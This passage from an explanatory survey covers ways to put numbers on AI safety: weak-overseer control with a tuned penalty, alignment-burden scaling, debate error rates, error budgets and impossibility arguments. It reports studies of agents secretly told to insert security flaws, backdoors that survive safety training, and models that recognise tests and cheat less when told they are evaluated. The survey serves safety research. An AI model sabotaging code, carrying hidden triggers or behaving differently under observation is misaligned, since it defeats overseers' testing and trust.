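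A developer could adjust the system during use to keep its error rate near a chosen target, instead of measuring the rate before release. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does this with a group of weak overseers and a single parameter, λ, that controls how much they influence the system.

1. A strong AI agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is a safe default, such as doing nothing.
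2. The overseers score every action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the default's.
3. The system takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.
4. If the action turns out to be harmful, λ rises by η × (1 − target), where η is a step size. If it is harmless, λ falls by η × target.

The guarantee follows from counting the steps. After T decisions, F of them harmful, the changes to λ add up to η × (F − target × T). Above some level λ_safe, the system always picks the default and does no harm, so λ can't rise more than one step past that level. If λ starts at zero, the harmful share is therefore at most

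target + (λ_safe/η + 1)/T.

This holds for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary has chosen. It has no hidden constants, but the developer needs an estimate of λ_safe to use it.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each problem with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, the most thorough patch came from an agent with secret instructions to insert a security flaw. The overseers were ten calls to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call received the patch and four randomly chosen files, with no information about what kind of flaw to look for.

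| Target for flawed patches | Flawed patches used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Weak overseers thus kept a stronger agent close to the target, and a regulator could write such a target into a rule. But at the 5% target, the system solved about half as many problems as it did without oversight, and only slightly more than the low-effort default.

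A second experiment used text adventure games in which unethical actions are labeled. With a target of 5%, the violation rate over 100 steps was 6.2%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. Overman and Bayati attribute the excess over the target to the run being short. If λ_safe is 1, the second term of the bound is 11 percentage points for 100 steps at the games' step size, and 1.4 points for the 300 software problems.

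The controller needs feedback on whether each action was harmful. This was easy to provide in the software experiment because the researchers had planted the flaws. The paper shows that random errors in this feedback average out, and delays matter little. Errors in one direction are worse. If a reviewer misses half the flawed patches, the controller will hold the detected flaw rate at 5% while the true rate rises to 10%.

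The method also offers little protection against catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. With the values used above for the software problems, the second term takes 4.3 million decisions to fall to one in a million, which is slightly worse than the rule of three. The controller also raises λ only after something harmful has happened. Until then, it keeps lowering λ, even to the point where the overseers have no effect. This is sensible for bugs that someone can fix the next day, but not for an accident that must never happen.

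### Measuring how the effort grows

A different kind of measurement looks for trends across models, in the hope of predicting how hard the next one will be to make safe. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines the alignment burden as the effort that a given method needs to bring a model down to a fixed failure rate. He models it as

burden = a × Nᵏ,

where N is the size of the model. If k is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model. If k is above 1, a developer has to spend a growing share of resources on safety. Each type of risk can have its own k.

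Canale wrote down his analysis plans before making the measurements, which left him less room to pick favourable results. He first reanalysed public data on the Pythia family of models, where the task was to train classifiers until fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded. The computing power needed grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. He then ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

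| Problem to correct | Exponent k | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on classifiers (Pythia) | 0.60 | burden grows more slowly than the model |
| False answers | −0.05 | burden hardly changes |
| Stated risky dispositions | 0.48 | burden grows more slowly than the model |
| Flattering the user (sycophancy) | 0.89 | undetermined |
| Planted backdoor | none | undetermined |

The backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. When Canale knew the trigger, training on 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour. When he didn't, the behaviour survived safety training at four of the five model sizes. The exponents therefore describe problems that have already been found, and a developer's worst problem may still be undiscovered.

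Small models can also make the total burden seem to grow more slowly than it will in larger models. Suppose the burden is 100 × N^0.5 + N^1.2, for two risks that grow at different rates. At N = 1 the overall exponent is about 0.51, and the second risk barely affects it. By N = 1,000 the exponent is 0.89, and by N = 1,000,000 it is 1.2. Canale proves that for any sum of such terms, the exponent can only stay the same or rise as models grow. In the Qwen pilot, the local exponents approached 1 at the larger sizes.

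Even a well-measured exponent leaves a wide range of possible burdens for larger models. The 95% interval for the Pythia exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78, so the burden for a model 1,000 times larger could be 18 to 220 times as great. The target of 10% successful attacks is also very loose for a safety case. Canale makes no claim about how the burden grows for current frontier models.

Joshua Engels and colleagues studied oversight in a similar way in 2025. They gave AI systems Elo ratings, as in chess, for overseeing and for evading oversight, and related these to general ability. They estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger chess player scores about 10 points in every 11 games. Even with the best arrangement of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, the estimated success rates were 51.7%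 for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other games.

Results don't always get worse as models get larger. Canale cites a preprint on training with a lie detector. With a detector that catches 99% of lies, the share of undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. This decline was robust only for detectors that catch at least 80% of lies.

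### Error rates in debate experiments

Experiments with language models have measured error rates for debate, though mostly with untrained debaters. In a 2024 study, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges scored 76% with debate and 48% without help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks the same year. According to Canale's summary, stronger debaters raised the accuracy of model judges only modestly.

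Debate helped, but people still made errors about 12% of the time. This is close to the liar's 11% success rate in the 2018 game with handwritten digits, although the tasks have little in common. For a safety case that allows only one error in 10,000, the 12% rate would have to be about 1,200 times lower.

The 12% figure doesn't measure what the theorems predict. Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments from several samples but didn't train the debaters by repeated play, so there is no reason to expect an equilibrium. Guan and Hou did train small models against each other, but the models didn't reach the honest equilibrium. An experiment that tested the theorems would have to report both the error rate and how much either debater could still gain by changing strategy.

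All these studies are possible because they use questions with known answers. By the rule of three, they are also too small to show that errors are very rare. About 4,000 questions are enough to measure an error rate of 12% to within one percentage point, but too few to show an error rate below one in 10,000, even if every answer is correct.

### Models that suspect a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which became harder to defend during 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

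To see why this matters, take the worst case, a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of tests, only the other 1 − r provide any evidence about its behaviour in use. After n clean trials, the bound on the failure rate in use is

3/(n × (1 − r)).

If r is 0.96, the bound is 25 times weaker, and three million trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 40,000. The real value of r for Mythos 5.2 may be much lower, because a model can consider whether something is a test without concluding that it is.

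Asking models what they suspect isn't a reliable way to estimate r. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor was slightly worse at identifying evaluations (72%) but disclosed its awareness much more often (11%).

Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs that they are aware of being tested, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the results for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the internal evidence linked this awareness to a real choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema notes that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Without knowing the size and direction of the effect, nobody can correct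 the measured failure rate for it.

One small experiment does measure how much models change their behaviour when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who saw only the 7% would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating in the unlabelled version by a factor of about five. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

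Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use, and all six behaved worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for improved its behaviour substantially if the explanation was correct and worsened it if the explanation was wrong. A model might, for instance, proceed despite a warning because it thinks the test is about persistence.

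The two results may be compatible, because the line that peralice added revealed both that the model was being tested and what the test was for. If so, a model's guess about what the evaluator wants could matter more than whether it suspects a test. In that case a developer can't fix the problem with a standard safety factor, because the results may need correcting up or down, and the correction may change with the wording of each test.

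Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has started to track the gap directly. Data from real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but failures are again hard to notice because nobody plants them or knows the right answers in advance. More trials of the same kind don't help with recognition either. In the worst case above, making the tests realistic enough to lower r from 0.96 to 0.5 would improve the bound as much as running 12.5 times as many trials.

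## Whether theorems and measurements together give a usable number

Testing can't rule out very rare failures when an expert needs two weeks to check each answer. A debate theorem can put an upper limit on how often such failures happen, but only if someone uses measurements to fill in its parameters and show that its assumptions hold. The hope is that these measurements are easier than observing the failures, much as cryptographers estimate the work needed to break a key without breaking it.

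### An argument in five premises

The case for getting a failure probability this way rests on five premises:

1. The debate protocol has a concrete bound, which gives an error rate once someone fills in its parameters.
2. Researchers can measure those parameters: K, ρ or β, depending on the protocol, and the rate of human error.
3. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium, and the developer knows how close.
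4. The questions that users ask resemble the ones used for the measurements.
5. The setting tolerates the errors that remain.

If all five hold, the repeated protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has an error rate of at most about 1.01 × α, where α is the most that either debater could still gain by changing strategy. If α is 0.001, a system that gives a million answers a year gets at most about 1,010 of them wrong on average. If each wrong answer can cost at most £10, the expected loss is at most about £10,100 a year, which a developer could budget for.

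Concrete bounds already exist, and the newer ones, 1/ρ^d and (1 − β)^t, have no hidden constants. Other constants may be too large to use, such as the 20 million human answers in doubly-efficient debate. Proofs can also be wrong, as the main prover-estimator theorem was for about a year, but a computer can check them. The remaining risk is that a correct theorem describes a different system from the one the developer built. For example, it may assume that two copies of a model can't see each other's answers, when the real copies share a log file.

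### Measuring K, ρ, β and human error

K describes a worst case, so sampling tends to underestimate it. Suppose a procedure has 1,000 steps and its verdict depends heavily on one of them. A researcher who alters 100 random steps, one at a time, has a 90% chance of missing the important one and therefore reporting a K that is far too small. Calculating K from the instructions is safer, as for the contract with 51 readers per clause. A model that predicts human answers would also make it practical to alter all 1,000 steps, but the result would depend on how accurate the predictions are.

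ρ is easier because Bob calculates it during the debate, so nobody has to know it in advance to keep false claims out. Researchers do need to find out how often an honest Alice has an argument within the agreed limit, since otherwise the system may be safe but useless. Buhl and colleagues make a similar point about prover-estimator debate, which they expect to return no answer on unstable questions. They still left a blank in their safety case where the evidence for stability should go. UK AISI has called for experiments that slightly change the answers of people and AI systems to see whether the final verdict moves.

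How accurate these measurements must be depends on the formula. If the true K is 10% higher than the measured one, the debate needs 21% more human answers. If the true ρ is 10% higher, a debate with six rounds needs 77% more runs, and one with 20 rounds needs almost seven times as many. If the true β is 0.27 instead of the measured 0.3, the verifier needs about 13% more checks.

When a model stands in for human judges, the total error combines the people's own mistakes with the model's disagreement with them. If people are wrong on 1% of the disputed claims and the model disagrees with them on 0.5%, the combined error is at most 1.5%. Researchers can measure the disagreement directly, although Buhl and colleagues warn that the model might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps to help the system in training. To measure the people's own errors, researchers can use "sandwiching",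 in which non-experts work with an AI system and experts then grade the results. But UK AISI points out that tasks experts can grade may be unusually easy to oversee.

One partial answer is to test an assumption of the theory instead of the final answers. If the theory requires people to judge only short, self-contained claims, researchers can measure whether accuracy on such claims falls as debates get longer, without needing questions beyond human ability.

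### Training, new questions and remaining errors

Buhl and colleagues divide the claim about equilibrium into three parts: efficient debaters that play near equilibrium exist, training has settled, and it has settled near the global equilibrium. A proof can establish that such debaters exist, and flattening rewards are some evidence that training has settled. The third part is much harder to support, because a model that knows something from experience may need an enormous tree of arguments to justify it step by step. Training might therefore never find the honest strategy, even if the model isn't hiding anything.

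One proposal is to estimate what further exploration would gain by sampling many attempts from a trusted model and taking the best. With 1,000 samples, this has at least a 95% chance of finding any given strategy that the model uses at least three times in 1,000. It can easily miss rarer strategies, so it doesn't give an upper limit on α.

A developer could instead estimate how often its alignment method fails by testing it repeatedly. UK AISI proposes a test in which a red team trains a bad goal into a model, and researchers who don't know how the red team did it then apply the alignment method. If the bad behaviour disappears in all of 60 such trials, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the method fails on fewer than 5% of such models. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 trials, each with its own training run. The estimate applies only to the kinds of models that a red team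 can make, and goals that arise naturally may be harder to remove.

Differences between test questions and real ones can be put into the formula too. If no kind of question is more than w times as common in use as in the tests, the error rate in use is at most w × ε. An ε of 0.001 and a w of 10 give 1%. If some kinds never appeared in the tests, this bound fails, but another may still work:

error rate in use ≤ ε + s,

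where s is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of questions give to any group of questions. Unfortunately, a model that can tell test questions from an equal number of real ones with 80% accuracy proves that s is at least 0.6, which makes the bound useless.

The per-question guarantee in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* avoids some of this difficulty. It requires only that Bob still plays honestly and the judges are still right on new questions, not that Alice behaves the same way. These assumptions could also fail on unfamiliar questions, but there are fewer assumptions to fail.

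The remaining errors may be important even if there are few of them. Navaie argues that mainstream AI research improves average performance, while alignment research has to limit the worst outcomes, including those that an adversary or the system itself causes. On this view, a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Even a very low error rate can also produce regular failures when a system makes many decisions. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) gives the example of a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of one in a billion, which would fail about every 11.6 days.

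The best reply is to use debate only in low-stakes settings. For riskier settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest using debate to assess many candidate actions before any takes effect. They also think that if a theorem showed the error rate was below ε, people should in practice give significant weight to the possibility that the system is not badly misaligned at all. That may be reasonable, but it is a judgement about AI systems that doesn't follow from the theorem.

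### How measurement rescued generalization bounds

Machine learning offers a precedent for filling in a theorem with measurements. A generalization bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. One of the simplest says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where b is the number of bits needed to describe the model and n is the number of independent training examples. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has a b of 16 billion. With a million examples, the last term is about 74, so the bound limits the error rate to some 7,400%. Researchers call such bounds vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the problem largely to the immense number of parameters in modern networks.

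The solution was to measure how much information a trained network contains. If researchers could compress this model to 29,000 bits without making it worse, the last term would be only 0.1. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy applied a related idea by measuring how much random noise a trained network's weights could tolerate, since weights that tolerate more noise need fewer digits to describe. For networks that recognized handwritten digits, they got error bounds of roughly 16% to 22%, while the real error rate was about 3%.

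The first useful bounds for language models came later, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), which used compression and covered models with up to about 800 million parameters. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) note in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that the compressed models wrote poor text and that the bounds were vacuous for larger models. They counted every token (a word or part of a word) as a data point instead of every document. In the simple formula above, a trillion data points would reduce the last term from 74 to 0.07 without any compression.

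Tokens in a document aren't independent, so Lotfi and colleagues used martingales, a tool for sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. These bounds cover only new continuations of the training contexts, so they don't guarantee good performance on new documents.

Later bounds use more measurements. The bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) depends on the number of parameters per training token, how much the model's loss varies between tokens, and how much performance the model loses when its weights are rounded. The last two shrink as models grow. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts about 10,000 internal features instead of a billion parameters. The table gives its results in bits per token,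 where lower is better.

| Model | Random guessing | Guaranteed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.62 | 14.84 | 7.37 |
| Gemma-2B | 17.97 | 13.60 | 6.43 |

For Gemma-2B, the guarantee is equivalent to narrowing the next token down to about 12,400 equally likely options out of 256,000, while the measured figure is equivalent to about 86. The guarantees in the table used 200,000 calibration samples. With only 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small was worse than random guessing.

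*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning in which a program can check the answers. Debate training is also reinforcement learning, but its rewards come from a judge who may be wrong.

This history is encouraging for debate theory because a seemingly hopeless bound became informative once researchers replaced a crude count with a measured property. After nine years, though, the bounds are still loose, and they concern averages over data like the training data. For an ordinary model, testing on 10,000 fresh questions gives a better estimate of the error rate, with a 95% upper bound at most about 1.2 percentage points above the observed rate. Debate is meant for questions where such a test is impossible. A theorem would be more valuable there, but its users could not easily tell if its number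 was wrong.

### The error budget

Any probability that a theorem supplies is conditional on its assumptions. The probability of harm therefore satisfies

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if all assumptions hold) + P(at least one assumption fails).

Suppose a developer uses a rewindable proof with an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ and thinks there is a 5% chance that some assumption is false. The two add up to about 5%, so reducing the error to 2⁻⁸⁰ would make no practical difference.

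Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about scientific risk estimates in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They considered arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, couldn't destroy the Earth. If an argument gives a one in a billion probability of disaster, but one in 1,000 arguments of that quality contains a serious flaw, we can infer little about the actual risk from the one in a billion figure. They distinguished flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. In the case of debate, the theory might be sound and the arithmetic correct while the model, in which human judgement is an oracle, leaves out something important.

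The 5% could come from the five premises, as in this invented budget:

| What might be wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| The theorem doesn't describe the system | 0.5% |
| The measured parameters are wrong | 1% |
| Training didn't get close enough to equilibrium | 2% |
| Real questions differ too much from the measured ones | 1% |
| The setting is less tolerant than the developer thinks | 0.5% |
| Total, at most | 5% |

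The sum of the probabilities is an upper limit on the overall probability of failure, even if the failures are related. The developer gains most from reducing the largest entries. Here, 300 red-team trials without a failure might lower this limit more than any improvement to the proof.

A very small first term is still useful when the system makes many claims, because the chance of accepting a false one grows with use. The doubt about the assumption doesn't grow, because if the AI has no storage outside the state that the verifier restores, the assumption holds for every claim. Over a million false claims, an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ per claim adds up to about a one-in-a-million chance of accepting any of them, while an error of one in 1,000 would let through about 1,000. To keep the first term below 0.1% for the year, the verifier would need about 59 checks per claim at β = 0.3, compared with 80 for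 the published level.

The 5% is also an upper limit, because a false assumption doesn't always lead to harm. If other safeguards would prevent harm in 49 out of 50 such cases, the total falls to about 0.1%. Those safeguards have to work when the debate argument has failed, possibly because the model is deceptive, so the developer can't just reuse a success rate measured on well-behaved models.

### Combining partly independent arguments

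UK AISI describes asymptotic guarantees as "one piece" of a safety case, to be combined with tests of the model's behaviour and evidence from inside the network. Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent arguments could make a decent case even if each has flaws.

Suppose two arguments for safety each have a 5% chance of being unsound. If they fail independently, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. Now suppose they both rely on an assumption that has a 2% chance of being false, such as the assumption that human judges recognise serious errors, but otherwise fail independently. The chance that both are unsound is then about 2.1%. Adding a third such argument that relies on the same assumption would only reduce the chance that all of them are unsound to 2.0%.

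Safety engineers call arguments that combine different kinds of evidence multi-legged arguments. Bev Littlewood and David Wright analysed a simple case in 2007, with testing as one leg and formal verification as the other. In a plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. They also found that adding a second leg can reduce overall confidence, even when its evidence is entirely favourable. This may happen if a perfect test record makes it more likely that the tests can't detect failures.

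The same could happen with debate. If human graders find no judging errors in ten thousand debates, the judges may be excellent, or the graders may share their misconceptions. Evidence from inside the network would add more than another set of human-graded tests, provided that interpreting it doesn't depend on the same judgements.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of methods for obtaining a probability more directly in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). People write a world model, which describes what an AI system's outputs would cause, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes. A verifier then checks each proposed output and proves an upper limit on the chance of breaking the specification. For example, it might prove that a component has at most a 1% chance of getting hotter than 15°C.

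The framework also allows weaker proofs, such as a proof that a calculation will converge on a valid limit given enough computing power. Without a rate of convergence, nobody knows how much computing power is enough, and an asymptotic guarantee about debate training has the same gap.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs apply only to simplified descriptions of the world. His example was the Perseverance Mars lander, whose software guarantees didn't cover the physical landing. Supporters reply that the world model can be incomplete as long as it errs on the side of caution. To show that a virus can't infect people, they suggest checking that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell by interacting with a protein on the cell's surface. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but that error isn't dangerous.

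The verifier supplies the first term of the error budget, and doubts about the world model and specification belong in the second. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) considers it a strong assumption that a world model will be accurate enough in an open and changing environment. Supporters would reduce the risk by verifying the system for only a short period at a time, comparing the model's predictions with events as they happen, and handing control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge.

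This approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots, as its supporters accept. Debate is for open-ended questions for which nobody can write a complete specification, such as whether a research paper is misleading. The two approaches could therefore provide risk estimates for different uses of AI.

### The safety engineers' critique

Engineers who work on aircraft and reactors also object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In established industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Most AI safety cases argue only that a finished model is safe to release. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and firing birds at them is only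 one step in showing that they are safe.

Their process begins with a list of hazards. Engineers remove the hazards they can and make the others less likely or less severe, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues apply this to work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported cutting the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Someone would have to accept responsibility for the risk that remains or pay for further measures.

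They note that most analysis in AI safety cases is qualitative, but they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on frontier AI and doubt that formal methods will work on large general-purpose networks. British regulators often use a principle called ALARP, under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer can sometimes apply it without an exact probability. If running twice as many debates on critical outputs would halve the number of false claims that get through, and costs little, the developer should do it whatever the current risk is.

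The criticism about timing applies only partly to the debate sketch, because the sketch's main evidence concerns how the developers train the system. But an error rate from a debate theorem covers only one hazard, wrong answers. A hazard list for the same research agent would also have to include correct advice that serves a hidden aim, staff who rely on the agent too much, and people who ignore the deployment rules.

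### Proofs that no guarantee is possible

If general safety guarantees were provably impossible, this work on parameters might be pointless. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no method of checking alignment can be sound (approve only aligned systems), complete (approve all aligned systems), and tractable (finish in polynomial time) at once.

Part of the argument uses a known result that checking simple properties of neural networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can handle every network. Like DEBATE = PSPACE, this result describes growth in the worst case and gives no number for any particular network. In the paper's experiment, a fast but rough method could certify only 49% of the region where a tiny network was supposed to be safe. But the network had two inputs and 32 hidden units, so it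 has at most 529 linear pieces, and an exact method could check them all on a laptop.

In the other part, Agarwal argues that a fast checker sees a system's outputs on only finitely many inputs, so an unsafe system can always behave badly on inputs the checker hasn't tried. This holds for a checker that can only query the system. But Agarwal defines a checker as receiving the system itself, and the proof doesn't cover one that reads the system's weights. In the paper's main example, a system has a single weight θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, so anyone who can read θ can check alignment immediately and without error.

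Agarwal also accepts that a checker can work if it is allowed a small probability of approving a misaligned system, which is all that a safety case with an error budget requires.

Yao makes stronger claims, and several of the proofs don't support them. One theorem says that checking whether an error rate is below a threshold is intractable in the worst case. The proof works only for thresholds below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits, yet the paper applies it to a threshold of one in a billion for any sufficiently complex system. That threshold is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is 29 or less. Such a system has at most 537 million possible inputs, so a computer could try them all. For larger systems, by the rule of three, about 3 billion error-free random tests would be enough. That is a large number, but it doesn't grow with the size of the system.

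According to another theorem, safe systems have measure zero, so a random choice of weights would never produce one. The proof does not account for systems that are safer than required. If the required safety margin is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.2, all networks with nearly the same weights are safe too. In the paper's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met its safety threshold.

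The paper also describes a backdoor that would supposedly take exponential effort to detect. As constructed, it causes a catastrophe on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would reveal it 99.9% of the time. A backdoor with a rare secret trigger would be much harder to find, as Canale's experiments suggest. A developer should include that possibility in the error budget, but it doesn't prove that an error budget is impossible.

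*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* has a more limited result. It proves that when agents must approximately agree on a set of objectives, and there are enough agents or objectives, a large overhead is unavoidable however much computing power they have. It also gives algorithms that achieve agreement in restricted cases. This is a good reason not to promise alignment with all human values, but a debate about whether one research answer is correct has a much narrower objective.

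Großmann cites both Agarwal and Yao but concedes that worst-case results don't rule out guarantees for restricted systems. Another argument in the paper seems stronger. Even if each AI system meets its specification, a group of them may not, and the group may then change the institutions around it. In one study the paper cites, simulated agents each had a default opinion, but pressure to conform drove the population to the opposite one. A failure probability for one research agent in an offline datacentre can be useful, but multiplying it by the number of agents in an economy wouldn't give the risk to the economy.

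### Choosing between protocols

Even if nobody turns complexity results into a probability, they can at least help researchers choose between protocols. Barnes and Christiano saw that limiting the debaters' computing power shrank the solvable class from NEXP to MA, which was a reason to look for a new protocol whatever the old one's failure rate. The theorem by Barbara and colleagues is likewise a reason not to look for a proof from a single untrusted AI that takes little computing power and works for every computation.

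Ranking the surviving protocols still requires the constants that O-notation leaves out. Doubly-efficient debate scales better than having 51 people read each clause of the contract, because the number of human judgements it needs depends only on K, not on the contract's length. But with the published constants, and if K stayed at 5, debate would save human time only for contracts with more than about 10 million clauses. A rewindable proof at the 2⁻⁴¹ sampling level would need about 56,000 checks for the 1,000-clause contract, which has only 51,000 answers to check.
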